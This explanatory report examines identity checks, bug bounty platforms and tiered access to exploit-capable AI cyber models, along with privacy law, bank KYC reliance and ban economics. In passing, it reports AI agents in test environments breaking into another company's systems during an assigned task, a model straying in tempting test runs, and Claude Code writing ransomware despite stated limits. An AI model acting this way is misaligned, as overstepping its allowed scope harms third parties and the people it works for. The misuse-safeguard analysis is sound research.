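Lena's ordinary work fits Anthropic's program well. Anthropic classes security work as internal or external, and every approved tier covers internal use. Bug bounty research counts as internal if the hunter does it independently and within the bounty program's rules. If a company hires her to test its website, that is external use and needs a separate approval. For that approval, Anthropic asks for the name and title of a company officer, and a hunter who works only for herself may not have one.

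She is most likely to reach the limit of her access when she moves from validating a flaw to developing an exploit. For the password-reset flaw in the online shop, she could ask Claude to explain the faulty code and help confirm the problem on her own test accounts. But for a flaw in how a browser handles memory, she may have to build a working exploit to prove that an attacker could run code on someone's computer, and exploit development requires Red Team Access.

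Those two cases are hard to tell apart because researchers often validate a flaw by writing a small attack that triggers it. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may also block some work that a tier permits. Two hunters with the same approval could therefore get different answers to similar requests.

### What a bug bounty profile counts for

Anthropic accepts bug bounty profiles as supporting evidence. It prefers links it can check independently, and a screenshot usually isn't enough. It reminds applicants to make sure their bug bounty profiles are public.

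The profile doesn't replace any part of the application, so Lena still has to show her passport. No number of accepted reports would move her from Defense Access to Red Team Access. Anthropic describes profile links as a way to speed up its review, and doesn't publish a minimum reputation score or payout total.

Anthropic also wants the name on the evidence to match the person it is verifying. Lena's profile uses the pseudonym "tidepool" instead of the name on her passport. She could add her real name to the profile, but then every company she has ever reported to could connect it to "tidepool". Anthropic doesn't explain how else a hunter might prove that a pseudonymous profile is hers.

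An in-house team applying for Red Team Access has to prove that its organization has a serious security program. One accepted proof is a paid bug bounty program that is at least 12 months old. The online shop could therefore cite the program through which it paid Lena, even though Lena can't apply for this tier.

This rule makes some sense, because a company that has paid outsiders for a year to report its flaws is probably trying to fix them, and it owns the systems that its red team will attack. But the researchers who reported those flaws get no credit toward the same tier for their work, even though the company gets credit for paying for it.

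### Google's program for selected defenders

Google launched its Fairwind program in September 2026. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the participants as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also lists healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders the program prioritizes.

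Fairwind's members were the first to get Gemini 4 Argon when Google released it at the end of that month. The headline *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) suggests they got it with fewer restrictions than Blue users have. Google chooses participants based on the systems they protect. An independent bug hunter, who protects other people's systems one report at a time, doesn't fit any of the groups Google mentions.

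All three companies therefore give selected defenders early or less restricted access, and those backed by an organization get the most. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had argued that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models.

### Why the strongest access needs an organization

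Both OpenAI and Anthropic require individuals to provide at least an identity document. The document doesn't show whether Lena has permission to attack a particular system, whether someone else is using her account, or whether her laptop is secure. The additional requirements for organizations address these gaps more directly than a better passport check would.

The best example is the rule on permission, which requires an in-house red team applying to Anthropic to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. As a result, at least two people know about the test, and one of them is responsible for the systems being tested.

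By default, companies using GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must send requests from approved networks. If a criminal steals a company's login code and tries it from home, OpenAI's system should reject the request. A similar rule would be much harder for Lena to follow because she works from home, from conferences and probably through a VPN.

Honest users can also cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a task OpenAI had given them. GPT-5.6-Cyber wasn't involved, but it strayed in about one of every 18 runs of a later OpenAI test. OpenAI designed that test to tempt the model, so the rate in normal work should be lower. Still, a hunter with an excellent record could give such a model a legitimate task, and the model could attack somebody else's server while doing it.

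To prevent this, OpenAI advises running the model in an isolated environment, keeping it off the open internet, monitoring what it does and defining which systems it may touch. A security company is more likely than a lone hunter to have the staff and equipment for that. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes the same approach for consulting and security firms that use OpenAI's models for customers. The firm keeps control of the model, agrees on the limits of each engagement, and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them.

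Organizations also have more to lose. A person using a borrowed passport may lose only the login, but a penetration testing firm that misused Red access could also lose its clients and accreditation, and a court can seize money from its bank account.

These arguments support requiring controls, but an organization won't always have effective ones. The California defense contractor that hired a worker under the stolen name "Lan Duc N." had secrets to protect, and HackerOne's dishonest employee worked for one of the best-known companies in the field. When one company has as many as 75 approved users, Anthropic depends on that company to know who they are.

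### The hunters who are left out

Independent hunters can reasonably complain that the companies judge them by employment status rather than conduct. A hunter with ten years of careful reports gets the same Anthropic tier as someone who started last month, if both pass the identity check and describe plausible security work. A new employee on an approved red team can get access to exploit development as soon as an administrator adds them.

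Speed also matters in bug bounties, because programs generally pay only the first person to report a flaw. Anthropic's approved tiers all cover independent bug bounty work, so a security firm with Red Team Access can apparently use it to hunt for bounties. If the firm and Lena discover the same browser flaw on the same morning, the firm can have the model write the exploit that proves the flaw's severity, while Lena has to write hers by hand, so the firm will probably submit first.

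O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting such a model gives large companies a useful head start. But those companies depend on open-source projects whose volunteer maintainers lack the resources for the same compliance work and will have to deal with whatever flaws automated tools find. O'Shei expects equivalent models to become widely available eventually, and the projects will need to fix their flaws before then.

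Both companies have taken steps to address this. Anthropic lets individual maintainers apply for Defense Access. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it has also started a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. OpenAI has itself used GPT-5.6-Cyber to search for flaws in widely used programs, and is extending early access to Astra, with the standard safeguards, to more individual researchers through Blue. Maintainers mostly need to find and repair flaws, which the lower tiers cover. The missing tier probably matters more to bounty hunters whose pay depends on proving how serious a flaw is.

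Hunters have a better case on authorization than the rules recognize. When a company says it approved a test of its own servers, that statement is private, and Anthropic mostly has to trust it. A public bug bounty policy comes from the systems' owner, lists the systems that hunters may attack, and is open to anyone. An AI developer could compare Lena's target with that list before a model started work. Unlike her passport, this check would show whether the owner allows hunters to attack that target. It wouldn't secure her laptop or reveal who was using it.

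For now, Lena's two realistic ways to get stronger access are to take a job on an approved team or to set up a company.

Anthropic's second route is open only to organizations, but its requirements are easier to meet than that suggests. A testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. If Lena registered a business and reported her next serious flaw under its name, she might meet that condition with no employees. A firm with none of the listed proofs needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

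Lena would also need an account of the right type, her own domain, a properly secured computer and controls on its network traffic, and Anthropic could still turn her down. But meeting most of these requirements would make any hunter safer to trust with the model, and she could have met them without registering a company. The background check is the exception, since she would have to attest that her company had run one on her.

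## Passing a platform's verification result to an AI developer

Lena Novak has already shown her passport to HackerOne's vendor, and OpenAI and Anthropic would each ask her to show it again. HackerOne could spare her this by telling them that she passed the vendor's check. Neither developer offers that option in its application steps, and HackerOne doesn't mention it in its announcements about working with them, so for now it is only a proposal.

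### HackerOne's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic

HackerOne has arrangements with both developers, but the arrangements benefit the platform and its customers. In July 2026, HackerOne joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's controlled-access program for Claude Mythos 5 (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne uses the model only to secure its own infrastructure and products, not in customers' programs.

In September, HackerOne (2026) made OpenAI's cyber models available in three products that help companies find and fix flaws. Each customer decides whether to turn the models on. If the online shop turned them on, a model could search the shop's code for the flaws Lena is looking for, while she worked without it. HackerOne describes its hunters as a second layer of security alongside the models, but its announcement doesn't include model access for them.

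These deals could still make a handover easier to set up, because the companies already work together. They would need to agree on what HackerOne sends, who can withdraw it, and who is responsible if it is wrong.

### Four ways to pass on the result

| Design | What the developer learns | Who can revoke it | What a thief gains from Lena's stolen HackerOne account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to her public profile | Her handle, badge and public record, but not necessarily her name | HackerOne, by removing the badge; the developer notices only if it looks again | The ability to present her record as his own |
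| Signed statement from HackerOne | Whatever HackerOne includes, such as the date and type of check | HackerOne | A new statement, unless HackerOne first asks for a selfie or security key |
| Digital credential on her phone | The details she agrees to disclose | Whoever issued it | Nothing, without her phone and a way to unlock the credential |
| Fresh check by the developer | Her document details and usually her face | The developer | Nothing |

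A profile link is the simplest design. Lena could prove that "tidepool" is her profile by adding a one-time code from Anthropic to its text, but anyone who had taken over her account could add the code too. The green badge doesn't include her name, so Anthropic couldn't tell whether the profile and the passport belonged to the same person.

To get a signed statement, Lena would log in to HackerOne from the developer's application page and approve the transfer. HackerOne would then send the developer a short message, such as "the holder of this account passed a passport and selfie check on March 3, 2026". HackerOne would sign the message cryptographically so the developer could detect a forgery. The message would be valid for only that developer and only a few minutes. It should list the steps Lena completed and their dates, because HackerOne tells hunters to take a selfie only "if requested",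 and a check that Bugcrowd accepted may be years old.

If the message contained only "verified: yes", Lena could attach it to a friend's AI account, and the developer would have no name to compare with the account holder's. HackerOne could add her name, but the developer would then know who "tidepool" is. It could instead send a random reference number that stays the same for each hunter. The developer could use it to spot a second application from Lena, and investigators with a court order could ask HackerOne whose number it was. The developer wouldn't learn her name, but tracing her would be slower than looking up a name in the developer's own files.

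A digital credential would let Lena give the result to the developer herself. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, and the federal bank regulators define a verifiable digital credential as signed information about a person that is tied to a device and unlocked with, for example, a PIN or face scan. Private companies have begun to issue them. *Proof’s VDC launch brings together banking regulation, reusable identity and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes one that lets people verify their identity once and reuse the result at participating organizations.

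Lena may soon have a government digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official identity data and lets her choose which details to share. EU law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026. A company that wants to accept the wallet has to register and state what data it will ask for. With the wallet, Lena could prove her name to an AI developer without involving HackerOne. HackerOne could issue a separate credential for her bug bounty record, and if it later banned her for poor reports, it could revoke that credential without affecting her proof of identity.

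None of these designs would stop Lena from deliberately lending her identity to someone else.

### "Verified: yes" and a passport scan under EU law

Lena lives in Slovenia, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects her data. Under its rule of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. HackerOne's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists the purposes of its vetting data as fraud, background and sanctions checks for HackerOne Clear, penetration tests and rewards, and does not include deciding who may use an AI model.

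HackerOne could argue that the new purpose is compatible with the old ones. Under the GDPR, this depends on how closely the purposes are related, what the person would expect, how sensitive the data is and what the consequences could be. A hunter who showed her passport to collect a bounty probably wouldn't expect it to affect her access to Claude. The same problem would arise at Bugcrowd, which introduced its check to reduce low-quality submissions. A platform would face much less legal risk if it asked hunters for consent.

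The consent HackerOne already collects doesn't seem to cover sharing a hunter's verification result with an AI developer for access decisions. It lets HackerOne tell customers that a hunter has passed its checks, as part of services such as Clear. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but choosing Claude's users isn't a service HackerOne provides to it. Lena would need to agree to a new request that named the developer and listed the information it would receive.

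Her consent would count only if she could refuse without being penalized. That is realistic if she can take the developer's own identity check instead, but not if a HackerOne statement is the only way to apply. She could also withdraw consent later. HackerOne would then have to stop sending updates, and the developer would need to verify her identity itself or let the approval expire.

HackerOne also reserves the right to disclose data to prevent crime and fraud. This might cover a warning about a hunter who used a forged passport, but it would be a weak basis for routinely sending thousands of honest hunters' verification results.

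Passing on documents would also raise problems under the GDPR, which gives special protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. A private company will usually need explicit consent to process this data. The measurements that software takes from a passport photo to match a face are biometric data, though the photo itself isn't automatically. If HackerOne sent Lena's passport and selfie to the developer and the developer compared them again, both companies would be handling biometric data.

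A yes-or-no verification result is still personal data if it is attached to a researcher's account, but a thief couldn't use it to open a bank account in her name. The GDPR also limits companies to the personal data they need, so a developer that can make its decision from a yes or no would struggle to justify collecting her passport too.

Lena may not be able to force HackerOne to share the result. HackerOne's *Privacy Policy 2025* (2025), since replaced, listed a right to have personal data sent to someone else, which EU law provides in some circumstances. The right covers data that a person has supplied but, according to EU regulators' guidance, not conclusions that a company draws from that data. Lena might therefore be able to make HackerOne send Anthropic her passport scan, but probably not confirmation that she passed the check.

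A platform shouldn't pass any tax data to a developer. US rules appear to forbid a platform from sharing the result of a tax number match for this purpose, and a developer doesn't need Lena's tax form to decide which security requests to allow.

### How banks rely on each other's checks

US banks already have rules for accepting another institution's identity check. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* sets three conditions:

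- Relying on the other institution must be reasonable in the circumstances.
- The other institution must have a legal duty to run an anti-money-laundering program and must have a federal financial regulator.
- It must sign a contract to certify every year that it has such a program and will carry out the required parts of the bank's identity procedures.

When regulators adopted the rule in 2003, they explained that a bank would not be responsible for the other institution's failures if it met all the conditions. Otherwise, the bank would remain solely responsible for identifying its customer.

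A bug bounty platform would probably fail the second condition, because it isn't a regulated financial institution. It is more like a fintech company that signs up customers on a bank's behalf. Regulators hold the bank accountable for the fintech's mistakes in that arrangement, according to American Banker's *Solo pilots bank-fintech data sharing while Treasury watches* (2026). Similarly, FinCEN and the bank regulators require a bank that accepts a private digital credential to ensure that the issuer's authentication is as strong as its own.

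AI developers don't have to follow these rules, but the rules show what a developer would want to know before trusting a platform. A pilot of portable KYC that began in August 2026 tests a way to provide that information. Solo, the company that runs it, had 11 sponsor banks in its network at the time. The process works as follows:

1. A bank or fintech checks a customer and reports to Solo which steps it completed.
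2. Solo audits the institution's procedures and issues a reusable certificate.
3. A second bank sends Solo its own policy, listing the steps it requires.
4. Solo looks for a certificate for the same customer that meets or exceeds that policy, and sends the second bank the audited record.

The Paypers' *SOLO Network pilots bank reliance with US regulators* explains that the second bank still decides whether the record is good enough. Solo promises to cover certain legal losses if a bank relies on a certificate in good faith. It is too early to know whether the system catches impostors as well as separate checks do. The Paypers presents the pilot as a coordinated effort with four agencies, but according to American Banker, the US Treasury is only observing and does not endorse it.

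Bug bounty platforms could copy the matching step. Suppose Anthropic required a passport, a live selfie and a check less than 12 months old. Lena's HackerOne record would qualify if she had taken a selfie, but a three-year-old Bugcrowd check would be too old. The developer could then decide based on which checks the vendor had done, instead of relying on the word "verified".

A bounty platform would find it harder to copy Solo's promise to cover losses. A bank's loss from a bad identity check might be a fine or a fraudulent loan. If an impostor used an exploit-capable model to attack a hospital, most of the harm would fall on the hospital and its patients, and the total could far exceed what the platform could pay. HackerOne would have good reason to limit its liability, which would leave the developer with most of the risk.

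### What the IDScan breach means for hunters

Every new identity check can also create another copy of a hunter's document. On September 1, 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driver's licenses. The journalist Brian Krebs found his license there, with a timestamp from a trip in June 2025. His mother's scan was timestamped within a few seconds of his, and the two had handed their licenses to a Hertz clerk at the same time. Other people's records matched car rentals too, and one matched a trip that included a visit to a cannabis shop. These clues led to IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for businesses.

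IDScan later confirmed that an intruder had been in its systems from early April to September 2, 2026, but the sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year. The date on Krebs's scan doesn't show which account is right, because the intruder could have copied an old scan from storage.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, reports the company's preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people. Some people's licenses were probably scanned several times, but reaching 153 million would take about 11 scans per person. IDScan had not seen all the stolen data and didn't explain how it made its estimate.

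Much of the damage was possible because IDScan kept the scans after checking them. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) reports that IDScan stored every record by default and that customers on its cheapest plan couldn't change this. IDScan also advertised its security certifications, as Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) points out, so a hunter can't assume that a certified vendor will keep her passport safe.

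Six members of Congress wrote to IDScan and four other identity companies in November, urging them to collect, share and store less personal data (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). One of the other four was Persona, which runs the checks for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Krebs doesn't report a breach at Persona, and HackerOne, Bugcrowd, OpenAI and Anthropic don't use IDScan for the checks described earlier.

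The breach also makes other companies' checks less reliable. An impostor can submit a clear scan of a real license to any service that accepts uploaded images, which then has to rely on its face match and liveness check to stop him. Some of the stolen sets include infrared and ultraviolet images, which could help a forger make a physical card that passes a scanner at a counter. Phone cameras don't normally check those features.

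A breach at a bounty platform could harm some hunters more than a rental desk losing a scan of their license, because the platform can connect their legal names to their handles. Criminals whose tools Lena had exposed as "tidepool" could find out where she lives. She could replace her passport, but she couldn't change her face or date of birth.

Deleting the scans would reduce this risk and still leave users traceable. US banks must record an identity document's type, number, place of issue and dates, but the eCFR doesn't list a copy of the document among the required records. A platform could likewise keep Lena's name and a description of her passport and delete the images. It couldn't re-examine a suspected forgery after that, so it might keep the images for a few weeks first.

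### One shared check or several

Suppose Lena uses HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, and applies to both OpenAI and Anthropic. She goes through five checks with four vendors, because both developers use Persona. If each vendor had an independent 2% chance of leaking her documents in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 8%. If HackerOne passed its result to the developers, that would remove only Persona and lower the chance to about 6%. If all five companies shared one check, the chance would fall to 2%, but that vendor would hold every hunter's documents and be a more attractive target.

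A shared check would also wrongly reject fewer honest hunters. If two separate checks each rejected 10% of honest hunters, and the errors were independent, 19% would fail at least one. A shared check with the same error rate would reject only 10%, but those hunters would be shut out of both services unless they could try again or use another route.

Separate checks stop more impostors than a single shared check. If two independent checks each let through 5% of impostors, one in 400 would pass both, compared with one in 20 for the shared check. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a forgery good enough to fool one vendor may fool another.

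A mistake in a shared check would also reach every developer that relied on it. When OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, it could withdraw the affected approvals itself. If HackerOne found a similar fault, it would have to alert every developer using its results, and each would have to find and suspend the accounts involved.

For an individual hunter today, a fresh identity check is safer for the developer, but a platform statement that omits her name better protects her privacy. A government identity wallet could offer much of that security and privacy, because the developer would get a current, signed identity without a passport scan. Until wallets are common, a developer could accept a recent platform statement for its lowest access tier and offer its own check to anyone who prefers it or doesn't use a platform.

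Passing any verification result to an AI developer would give the platform more power over its hunters. If Lena's AI access depended on HackerOne's statement, she could lose both her bounties and her access to the model in a dispute over a few rejected reports. HackerOne should therefore tell the developer why it has withdrawn a statement, since an expired check, a forged passport and a ban for poor reports call for different responses. Lena should be able to see that reason and challenge it. Solo is a precedent, because Banking Dive describes it as a consumer reporting agency, and US law lets people see and dispute what such agencies report about them.

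## What a passed payout check should change in an access decision

An AI developer could use Lena Novak's passed payout check to hold her to one account, which can make a ban much more effective at keeping her out. The developer could also treat the result as a sign that she is less likely than other applicants to misuse an exploit-capable model, but the check does little to predict misuse.

### What each part of the check establishes

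In the table, "established" means the answer is wrong only if someone fools the check. "Partly" means the answer can be wrong even when the check works as designed. The record in the last row isn't part of the payout check, but platforms often have it.

| | Real person? | Person at the keyboard? | Lawful to pay? | Traceable later? | Skilled? | Will act lawfully? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax form | Partly | Not addressed | Partly | Partly | Not addressed | Not addressed |
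| Identity verification | Established | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Sanctions screening | Not addressed | Not addressed | Partly | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Payment method | Partly | Not addressed | Partly | Partly | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Record of paid reports | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Partly | Partly | Partly (past conduct only) |

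The table's only "established" entry assumes that the document-checking software is better than most of what DHS tested. The North Korean payroll cases show why the second column matters, since the employers' files described real Americans who weren't doing the work. HackerOne's dishonest employee belongs in the last column because the company knew who it had hired.

No part of the payout check addresses lawful use, so it can help predict misuse only if people who plan misuse find it harder to pass than honest people do.

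### How much a pass tells the developer

The likelihood ratio measures that difference. It is the chance that a would-be misuser passes divided by the chance that an honest applicant passes. A ratio of 1 means a pass carries no information, and a ratio close to 0 means misusers rarely pass.

The following numbers are invented. Of 1,000 applicants, 10 would misuse their access. The check passes 95% of honest people and 80% of misusers.

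| | Apply | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would misuse access | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Honest | 990 | about 940 | about 50 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. Multiplying the original odds of 10 to 990 by this ratio gives odds of about 8 to 940 among those who pass. The share of misusers falls from 1% to about 0.84%.

A failed check is more informative than a passed one. Misusers are four times as likely to fail as honest people (20% against 5%), so about 4% of those who fail are misusers. The rest are honest, which is a good reason to let a person review failures, as Anthropic does.

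The same arithmetic applies to security screening. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) compares two imaginary groups of 10,000 people who take the same fairly accurate lie detector test. Among criminal suspects, half of them guilty, at least 83% of those who fail are guilty. Among security employees, 10 of them spies, at least 95% of those who fail are innocent. The share of guilty people in the group affects the result more than the test's accuracy does.

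A lie detector at least tries to detect deception about wrongdoing. A passport check doesn't test for bad intentions at all, so its likelihood ratio for future misuse could easily be closer to 1 than in the example. Changing the inputs shows when the check matters more:

| Invented scenario | Misusers per 1,000 applicants | Honest people who pass | Misusers who pass | Misusers among those who pass | Honest people refused per misuser stopped |
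|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 95% | 80% | 0.84% | 25 |
| Honest people can retry | 10 | 99% | 80% | 0.81% | 5 |
| Half of misusers fail | 10 | 95% | 50% | 0.53% | 10 |
| Misusers are common | 200 | 95% | 80% | 17.4% | 1 |
| Misusers prepare better than honest people | 10 | 90% | 98% | 1.09% | 495 |

In the last scenario, the check makes the group slightly worse. This could happen if most misusers had a good camera and a passport that someone had willingly lent them, while honest hunters failed because their photos were blurred.

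The scenario with many misusers resembles a check that a developer applies only to suspicious accounts. Anthropic began doing something like this for ordinary Claude users in April 2026. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* reports that Anthropic asked selected users for a photo ID and a live selfie, sometimes because its systems had flagged their accounts. The same passport check stops far more misusers per honest person refused among suspicious accounts than among everyone who applies for cyber access.

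A small change in the share of misusers can still justify a check. In the original example, the check reduces the number of misusers with access from 10 to 8. If refusing an honest hunter costs $1,000 in lost work, the check is worthwhile when the average misuser would do more than about $25,000 of damage, and one attack on a hospital could cost far more.

The gain is also easy to lose. The National Research Council warns that an imperfect screen can give people a false sense of security and lead them to relax other precautions. If a developer watched verified users less closely, and each of the eight remaining misusers therefore did 25% more damage, total harm would return to its original level.

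### Why a ban needs one account per person

A ban works only if the banned person can't simply open another account. If a developer detects each misuse with probability 0.2 and bans the account at the first detection, a misuser commits five on average before the ban, counting the one that the developer detects. With ten replaceable accounts, the average is 50. In general, it is the number of accounts divided by the chance of detection:

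| Chance of detecting each misuse | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 500 |
| 20% | 5 | 50 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 |

Cutting a misuser from ten accounts to one therefore does as much good as making detection ten times better. These averages assume the misuser keeps going until the last ban. Even with a single account, the first misuse has an 80% chance of going unnoticed. Bans can limit someone who misuses a model every week, but they may come too late for someone who needs only one working exploit.

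In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed this problem as a game. Players meet in random pairs, and each gains 1 if both cooperate. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other player loses 1. When names are permanent, players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated last time, so they do better by cooperating. When new names are free, a cheat can take the 2 points, change names and meet the next player as a newcomer.

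Communities can discourage people from starting again under a new name by treating every newcomer badly for a while. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They prove that when players can change names freely and a few are malicious or make mistakes, no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation. Node.js imposes such dues when it refuses HackerOne reports from people without a track record.

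Honest newcomers therefore benefit from a reliable one-account rule. A developer can give Lena access on her first day, even if she doesn't have years of accepted reports, if it knows she can't return under another name after a ban.

The rule doesn't require the developer to know Lena's name. Ford and Strauss argue that online accountability usually fails because people can discard their identities, and rarely because they are anonymous. Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that is unrelated to a person's real name but that each person can get only once per community. A random reference number from HackerOne would serve the same purpose and be enough to enforce a ban.

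AI safety researchers also treat identity checks mainly as support for bans. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes KYC among a hypothetical developer's safeguards so that a banned beginner will struggle to open new accounts and will attract suspicion by trying. An attacker could also split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests across several accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to get.

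Clymer and colleagues also describe how a developer could measure the value of its bans. One group of testers tries to get forbidden answers from the model. Instead of banning them, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty. A separate team tries to get around the identity check, and the time this takes determines the penalty. For example, if replacing an account takes 30 hours and a tester would have lost three accounts, the developer adds 90 hours to the time the attack took.

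HackerOne and Bugcrowd could run the same test by hiring people to try to verify a second profile. An AI developer would learn more from the result than from the word "verified". The estimate from Clymer and colleagues would still apply only to lone beginners with less than $30,000, and a criminal group could spend more.

### The price of another identity

A one-account rule limits a misuser to one account per identity they can get. If another identity costs $30 and each account lasts for five misuses on average, the identity adds $6 to the cost of each misuse. Someone who expects to gain more than that from each misuse will keep buying identities.

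Published prices cover quite different things, but they give a sense of the range:

| What the buyer gets | Reported price | Identity cost per misuse, at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message code for a US account | $0.26 | $0.05 |
| Text-message code for a Japanese account | $4.93 | $0.99 |
| Iris scan registered with Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project | Under $30 | Under $6 |
| An American's name for long-term remote jobs | $3,450 or more | $690 or more |

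The prices for text-message codes are year-long averages from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It attributes the higher prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules, so document checks may raise the price of fake accounts even when they apply only to the phone number. The Worldcoin price is from Qian, and the last figure is what Audricus Phagnasay received for lending his identity to overseas IT workers.

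At any of these prices, an identity would be a minor expense for someone planning a six-figure ransom. An identity check is a bigger obstacle for people who need many accounts for low-value work. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from Claude, about 670 per account. If every account had required a different person's passport and face, the labs would have needed thousands of people to cooperate.

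According to Qian, recruiters travel to lower-income countries to find real people who will complete checks in person, and resellers then route many customers' requests through the resulting accounts. Anthropic sees only the reseller, who can be running again within hours of a ban. But Qian relies partly on informal conversations and doesn't estimate how many accounts get past the selfie check. The resellers also mostly sell ordinary access at a discount, so the market for accounts with cyber permissions could be much smaller.

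Stricter checks haven't ended the sale of verified accounts in banking. Resistant AI, a fraud detection company, set out to test whether criminals could buy a bank account that had already passed KYC. According to FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025), sellers bundle the login with the linked email account and the documents used to open the bank account. A bug bounty platform with weaker checks than a bank's should expect some of its verified accounts to be for sale too.

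### What a payment history adds

A bank deciding whether to trust a customer can look at past transactions as well as a passport. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this example to discuss how AI developers could vet users' identity and trustworthiness. For a bug bounty hunter, the equivalent of the transaction history is a record of paid reports without violations.

Such a record could be better evidence than the identity check. Suppose that, among the applicants who pass in the original example, 40% of the honest ones and 10% of the misusers have at least ten paid reports (these figures are also invented). The likelihood ratio is then 0.25, and misusers make up about 0.21% of the people with such a record, compared with 0.84% of everyone who passed. But requiring the record would turn away about 560 honest people, so it makes more sense for the developer to count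 it in a hunter's favor without requiring it.

Skill reduces the benefit of a good payout record, because a skilled misuser can do more damage. If people with ten paid reports are a quarter as likely as beginners to misuse access but can do four times as much damage, the expected harm per approved user is about the same. A developer should therefore give more weight to evidence of restraint, such as years of staying within programs' rules, than to the size of the bounties.

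A record also gives Lena something to lose. If HackerOne bans "tidepool" after six years, a borrowed passport can get her a new account but not her old reputation. This could deter her from misusing an AI model only if the AI developer reported the misuse to HackerOne and HackerOne acted on it. Someone who bought her account would have much less to lose, because they would have paid for the reputation instead of working for it.

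### Permission and intent

Neither a passport nor a payment history shows whether Lena is allowed to attack a particular system, so the developer still has to check that each target's owner has given permission.

Developers also can't assume that a model will enforce the limits they announce when they approve someone. Helton joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, apparently before it had tiers, and was told that approval didn't cover writing ransomware, but Claude Code then wrote it anyway. Helton concluded that the limits were closer to a suggestion than a hard control. One user's experience doesn't show how often this happened.

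Lena's intentions could change after she is approved, and a criminal can describe an attack as research. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) discusses an attacker who stole data on about 68,000 people from seven South Korean financial firms in September 2026. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had asked an AI assistant to write a security researcher's CV that listed the results of the attacks as experience. The attacker also used Claude Code and asked Claude to help find places to sell the data.

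CrowdStrike traced the attacker through folders left open on the internet, but has only moderate confidence that it has the right person. A verified account could have confirmed the name if the attacker had used their own passport, so Avis goes too far in arguing that the tracing shows an identity register wouldn't have helped. But an identity check wouldn't have revealed the attacker's intent, because the evidence for it was in the conversations, as with EncryptHub.

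### The policy argument over identity checks

Proposals to apply KYC to AI are older than today's cyber access programs. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government introduce KYC for companies that rent out the computing power needed to train advanced models. More recent papers apply it to the people who use the models.

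*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) develops the idea of differential access, which means arranging access to AI so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It matches the check to the risk:

| Approach | Identity requirements |
|---|---|
| Promote access | Basic login, minimal verification |
| Manage access | Multi-factor verification, with stricter KYC for stronger capabilities |
| Deny by default | Rigorous identity verification, comprehensive background checks, continuing assessment of trust |

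A payout check fits the middle level at most. The paper also separates the decision to approve someone from the later login that confirms it is the same person, and suggests that approvals could require regular renewal or end when a particular task is finished. Approving Lena only for the online shop's program, and only while it is open, would deal with permission better than a general approval.

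The same paper suggests that an independent body could accredit people as qualified cyber experts, because it might have more expertise than the AI developer or fewer conflicts of interest. A bug bounty platform has the expertise, but it would also have a reason to accredit its hunters generously, because its business depends on their productivity, which stronger models could increase.

OpenAI presents KYC as an objective criterion that avoids arbitrary choices about who gets access. That is an advantage over choosing partners privately, but an objective rule can still measure the wrong thing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that developers can exempt verified researchers from some safeguards and revoke their access if they misuse it, which again supports identity checks as a means of enforcement.

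*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filtering requests works badly for biological AI tools because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. It proposes verifying and monitoring users instead. This argument applies only partly to cybersecurity. A tester and a thief may ask for the same exploit, but the developer can often see which system the model is attacking, so inspecting what the model does remains useful.

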